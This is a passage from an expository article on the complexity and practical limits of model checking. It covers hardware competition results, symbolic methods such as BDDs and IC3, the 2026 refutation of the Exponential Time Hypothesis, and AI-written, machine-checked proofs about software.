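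On MDPs, the formula must also quantify over strategies, and *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism* (2020) shows that checking HyperPCTL is then undecidable. It becomes decidable if each strategy must always choose the same action in the same state. A model with 20 states and two actions in each has about a million such strategies. All the paper's applications need only these strategies, but a guarantee limited to them would not cover an AI controller that bases its actions on earlier events.

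*Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes* (Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, 2020) defines another logic, PHL, which quantifies over both strategies and runs. Model checking for PHL is also undecidable in general, but the paper gives separate methods for proving and refuting formulas in a fragment that includes probabilistic noninterference.

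## How far the complexity classes predict what tools can check

Complexity classes describe how the time or memory needed for the hardest inputs grows with input size, but a manufacturer wants to know whether a tool will finish on a particular design. The Hardware Model Checking Competition, which runs tools on circuits, offers some evidence about whether they finish in practice. A circuit with 1,000 one-bit registers has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰¹. When the input is a circuit rather than a list of its states, even reachability (whether the circuit can get to a given state) is PSPACE-complete.

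### What the hardware competition measured

*Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) gave each tool an hour, 16 processor cores and 120 GB of memory per problem. The table lists the tool that solved the most problems in each track. The two tracks with 330 problems contain the same circuits, one in word-level form, which uses whole numbers, and the other in bit-level form, which uses single bits.

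| Track | Problems | Best tool | Solved | Property holds | Property violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit-level safety | 330 | rIC3 | 274 | 175 | 99 |
| Bit-level liveness | 264 | nuXmv | 220 | 113 | 107 |
| Word-level safety | 330 | rIC3 | 267 | 170 | 97 |
| Word-level safety with arrays | 310 | Pono | 165 | 110 | 55 |

Unlike the falsification tools in ARCH-COMP, these tools prove properties as well as refute them, and more than half of each winner's answers are proofs. The organisers also made the test harder by removing 5,412 of the 20,532 available safety problems before drawing at random, because every participating tool could solve them within ten seconds. Still, every tool failed on 86 of the 594 bit-level problems and 171 of the 640 word-level ones.

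The best tool solved 83 per cent of the problems in both bit-level tracks, safety and liveness. This fits the theory, since both are PSPACE-complete here. But the liveness problems date from 2017 and describe different circuits from the safety problems, so the match may be a coincidence.

Arrays are clearly harder, with only 53 per cent solved. This may be partly because only three teams competed in that track. A possible theoretical reason is that the argument for PSPACE relies on storing one state at a time, and a state that includes an array can be far longer than the description of the circuit. An array with 32-bit addresses, for example, has 4.3 billion cells.

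In the bit-level tracks, a proof counted only if a separate program validated the tool's certificate. Validation took 33 hours in total, while solving took 900, including failed attempts. The validator rejected 9 of 992 certificates. *Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues) found that the winner of an earlier edition outperformed the best earlier tools even though it produced certificates and they did not. Tools that check circuits therefore already routinely produce the auditable certificates that Dalrymple and colleagues want from a verifier.

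### Why symbolic methods often succeed

None of the leading tools lists states one by one. An older approach stores sets of states as binary decision diagrams (BDDs), graphs that test one variable at a time and share identical parts. Suppose a ward has twenty pumps, and one bit per pump records whether it is in alarm. Of the possible combinations, 524,288 have an even number of alarms. The BDD for this set needs only 39 nodes, because after each pump it has to track only whether the number of alarms so far is odd or even.

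The size of a BDD can depend heavily on the order of its tests. A BDD for checking whether two 20-bit records are equal needs 60 nodes if it alternates between the records, but more than a million if it tests all of one record first, because it then needs a separate node for each possible value of that record.

Bounded model checking checks only whether a violation exists within k steps. It writes k copies of the transition rules as one propositional formula and gives it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make the formula true. Most solvers use conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). When guesses lead to a contradiction, the solver identifies the guesses that caused it and adds a rule that excludes that combination. The method finds short counterexamples quickly, but a search of k steps cannot rule out a violation at step k + 1. For example, a fault that appears only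 when a 40-bit counter reaches its maximum takes over a trillion steps to show.

IC3, an algorithm from 2011, proves safety properties without unrolling the model. It looks for an inductive invariant, which is a condition that is true in every starting state, stays true across every transition, and is false in every violating state. The SAT solver only has to check single transitions. When IC3 finds a state that could lead to a violation, it tries to exclude that state together with as many similar ones as possible. For a requirement on one pump, the invariant may not involve the other nineteen, in which case the proof doesn't need to distinguish between the 1.2 billion combinations of their states.

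These methods work well when a short formula can express why a design is correct. Engineers tend to build such designs because they have to understand what they build.

### A limit for every data structure

BDDs sometimes grow exponentially even with the best variable order. In *The size of BDDs and other data structures*, Ferrara, Liberatore and Schaerf proved, under a standard assumption, that no data structure of a very broad kind can always avoid this growth.

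Consider the set of starting states that satisfy a requirement EF φ, where φ describes a single state. Suppose some data structure could always store this set in polynomial size and let an algorithm test in polynomial time whether a given state belongs to it, no matter how long the structure took to build. Ferrara and colleagues encode planning problems, which are PSPACE-hard, so that all the difficulty lies in the starting state. The structure would then act as a short list of hints that let a polynomial-time algorithm solve any problem in PSPACE. This would collapse the polynomial hierarchy, a series of classes that begins with P and NP and lies within PSPACE, to its second level, which theorists consider very unlikely.

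The theorem concerns the exact set of answers, whereas IC3 can use any invariant that separates the reachable states from the violations. But a similar argument applies to invariants. If every true safety property had an invariant of polynomial size, an algorithm could guess it and confirm it with a few SAT queries, and the hierarchy would again collapse. So if the hierarchy does not collapse, as theorists believe, some correct circuits have no polynomial-size invariant for IC3 to find.

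### Letting a neural network propose the proof

A certificate can be much easier to check than to find, so the method that finds it doesn't have to be reliable. Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues apply this idea to LTL in *Neural Model Checking* (2024). They train a neural network to assign a number to each state in the product of the model and the Büchi automaton for the negated formula. The numbers must have a lower bound, never rise along a transition, and fall by at least a fixed amount whenever a run leaves an accepting state. No run can then visit accepting states infinitely often, so the model satisfies the formula.

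If the pump's alarms always last exactly one step, a certificate for GF idle needs only two numbers. The product state (alarm, never) gets 0 and all the others get 1. The only transition out of an accepting state goes from (dosing, never) to (alarm, never), and the number falls from 1 to 0. For the original pump, no certificate exists, as expected, because (alarm, never) has a transition to itself and its number would have to be lower than itself.

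The network learns from random runs, and a solver then checks the conditions on all transitions. If training goes badly, the check fails and the user gets no answer, but the solver cannot accept a false proof. On a set of standard hardware designs, the method outperformed leading academic and commercial model checkers. The method does not change the problem's complexity class, because the solver's task is still hard and the network may be too small to express any valid certificate.

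### What each hardness claim rests on

Some of the limits in earlier sections are theorems, and others depend on conjectures.

| Claim | Basis | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No algorithm checks MTL over infinite runs, or CTL on Petri nets | proof | stands |
| No polynomial-time algorithm checks LTL on MDPs, or CTL on open models | proof | stands |
| No polynomial-time algorithm checks LTL on a graph, or reachability in a concurrent program | proof of PSPACE-completeness, and the conjecture that P differs from PSPACE | conjecture open |
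| No polynomial-size structure can always hold the answer set | the conjecture that the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse | conjecture open |
| Certain verification algorithms are close to the fastest possible | the Exponential Time Hypothesis | hypothesis refuted |

If P differs from NP, it also differs from PSPACE. The blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 3 December 2026) calls P versus NP the biggest open problem in mathematics and advises against expecting AI to settle it soon.

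### The refuted hypotheses

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) held that 3SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(cn) time for some constant c above zero. The strong version, SETH, held that the best possible time approaches 2ⁿ as clauses are allowed to get longer. Both were refuted in October 2026. OpenAI's model found an algorithm that takes 2^O(n log log n / √log n) time, apart from a polynomial factor, for clauses of any fixed length. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presented another refutation, whose core algorithm an internal version of Anthropic's language model Claude found without human input. Both companies also produced proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

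The refutation affects results such as those in *Fine-Grained Complexity of Safety Verification* (Chini, Meyer and Saivasan, 2018). They study programs in which one leader thread and any number of identical contributor threads communicate through a single shared variable, and ask whether the leader can reach an unsafe state. If the leader has L states and the variable has D possible values, their algorithm takes about (L(D + 1))^(LD) × D^D steps, times a polynomial factor. When L and D are both 3, that expression is already about 1.4 × 10¹¹. Assuming ETH, they prove that no algorithm can run in 2^o(√(LD) log(LD)) time, and they call their own almost optimal.

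That proof is still valid, but it depends on a hypothesis now known to be false, so it no longer gives a reason to stop looking for a faster algorithm. The same is true of their ETH-based bound for programs with a fixed number of threads and a limit on how often permission to write passes between them. Their algorithms still work, and both problems remain NP-complete. They also give an algorithm whose time grows as 2^C, where C is the number of contributor states. Their argument that this is optimal relies on an assumption about the Set Cover problem, which is not one of the two refuted hypotheses.

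In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow points out that the consequences of ETH and SETH may still be true even though the hypotheses are false. The new 3SAT algorithm also doesn't improve on existing algorithms for NP problems such as Travelling Salesman, because translating them into 3SAT adds too many variables. A faster 3SAT algorithm therefore doesn't automatically speed up the leader's reachability problem, let alone a PSPACE-complete one.

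The algorithm also will not speed up the SAT solvers inside model checkers. Ignoring constants, its exponent, n log log n / √log n, falls to half of n only when n reaches 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷ variables. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated the actual threshold from the parameters in OpenAI's paper. The algorithm that achieves the stated bound is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow writes that no version of the algorithm will ever beat CDCL.

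### Proving one case of an undecidable problem

Undecidability means that no single algorithm gives the right answer in every case, but a particular case may have an easy proof. For example, no algorithm can check G ¬halt for all ward software that stores patient records without limit, but if no rule in one hospital's software sets the label "halt", a proof takes one line.

A sound proof system cannot prove G ¬halt (the program never halts) for every deterministic program that satisfies it. If it could, an algorithm could run any such program while listing all possible proofs, and would eventually see the program halt or find a proof that it never does. This would decide the halting problem, which is impossible. The same limit applies to AI systems that write proofs.

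A proof can be far shorter than a search through all the cases it covers. Fermat's Last Theorem concerns infinitely many numbers, so a search could never check them all. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of it in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems.

### Machine-written proofs about software

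The same approach now works on ordinary programs. Formal verification used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem, reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points and all inputs under 64 MB. They show that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so no test could try them all.

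*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs run to about 180 million lines. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian site OpenNET, reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. At about 33 lines per instruction, that proof is long for a human reader but tiny compared with the program's state space. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that earlier automated testing had missed.

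The libraries' proofs use a model of RISC-V, a relatively simple processor design. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a similar proof for x86 processors, which are more complicated and much more common. The proof covers a Linux process from start to finish, and its makers combined AI models with guidance from human experts.

A model checker and a proof-writing AI system fail in different ways. Given enough time and memory, a complete model-checking algorithm will determine whether a finite model satisfies a property, but in practice it may run out of either. If an AI system finds no proof, the property may be false, or it may be true but too hard for the system to prove. If it does find a proof, a separate program checks it, so nobody has to trust the AI system.

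These successes don't contradict the worst-case results, because the hardness proofs use models that encode arbitrary computations, whereas programmers usually have a reason to think their code works. The proofs for the 123 libraries concern crashes, which are among the simplest things to specify, so they aren't evidence that AI systems can prove non-interference for a whole hospital network or bound the probability of an overdose.

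As proofs become easier to produce, more of the work lies in deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. For the libraries, much of the model came from a processor's published rules, but no such rules exist for how a patient responds to insulin.
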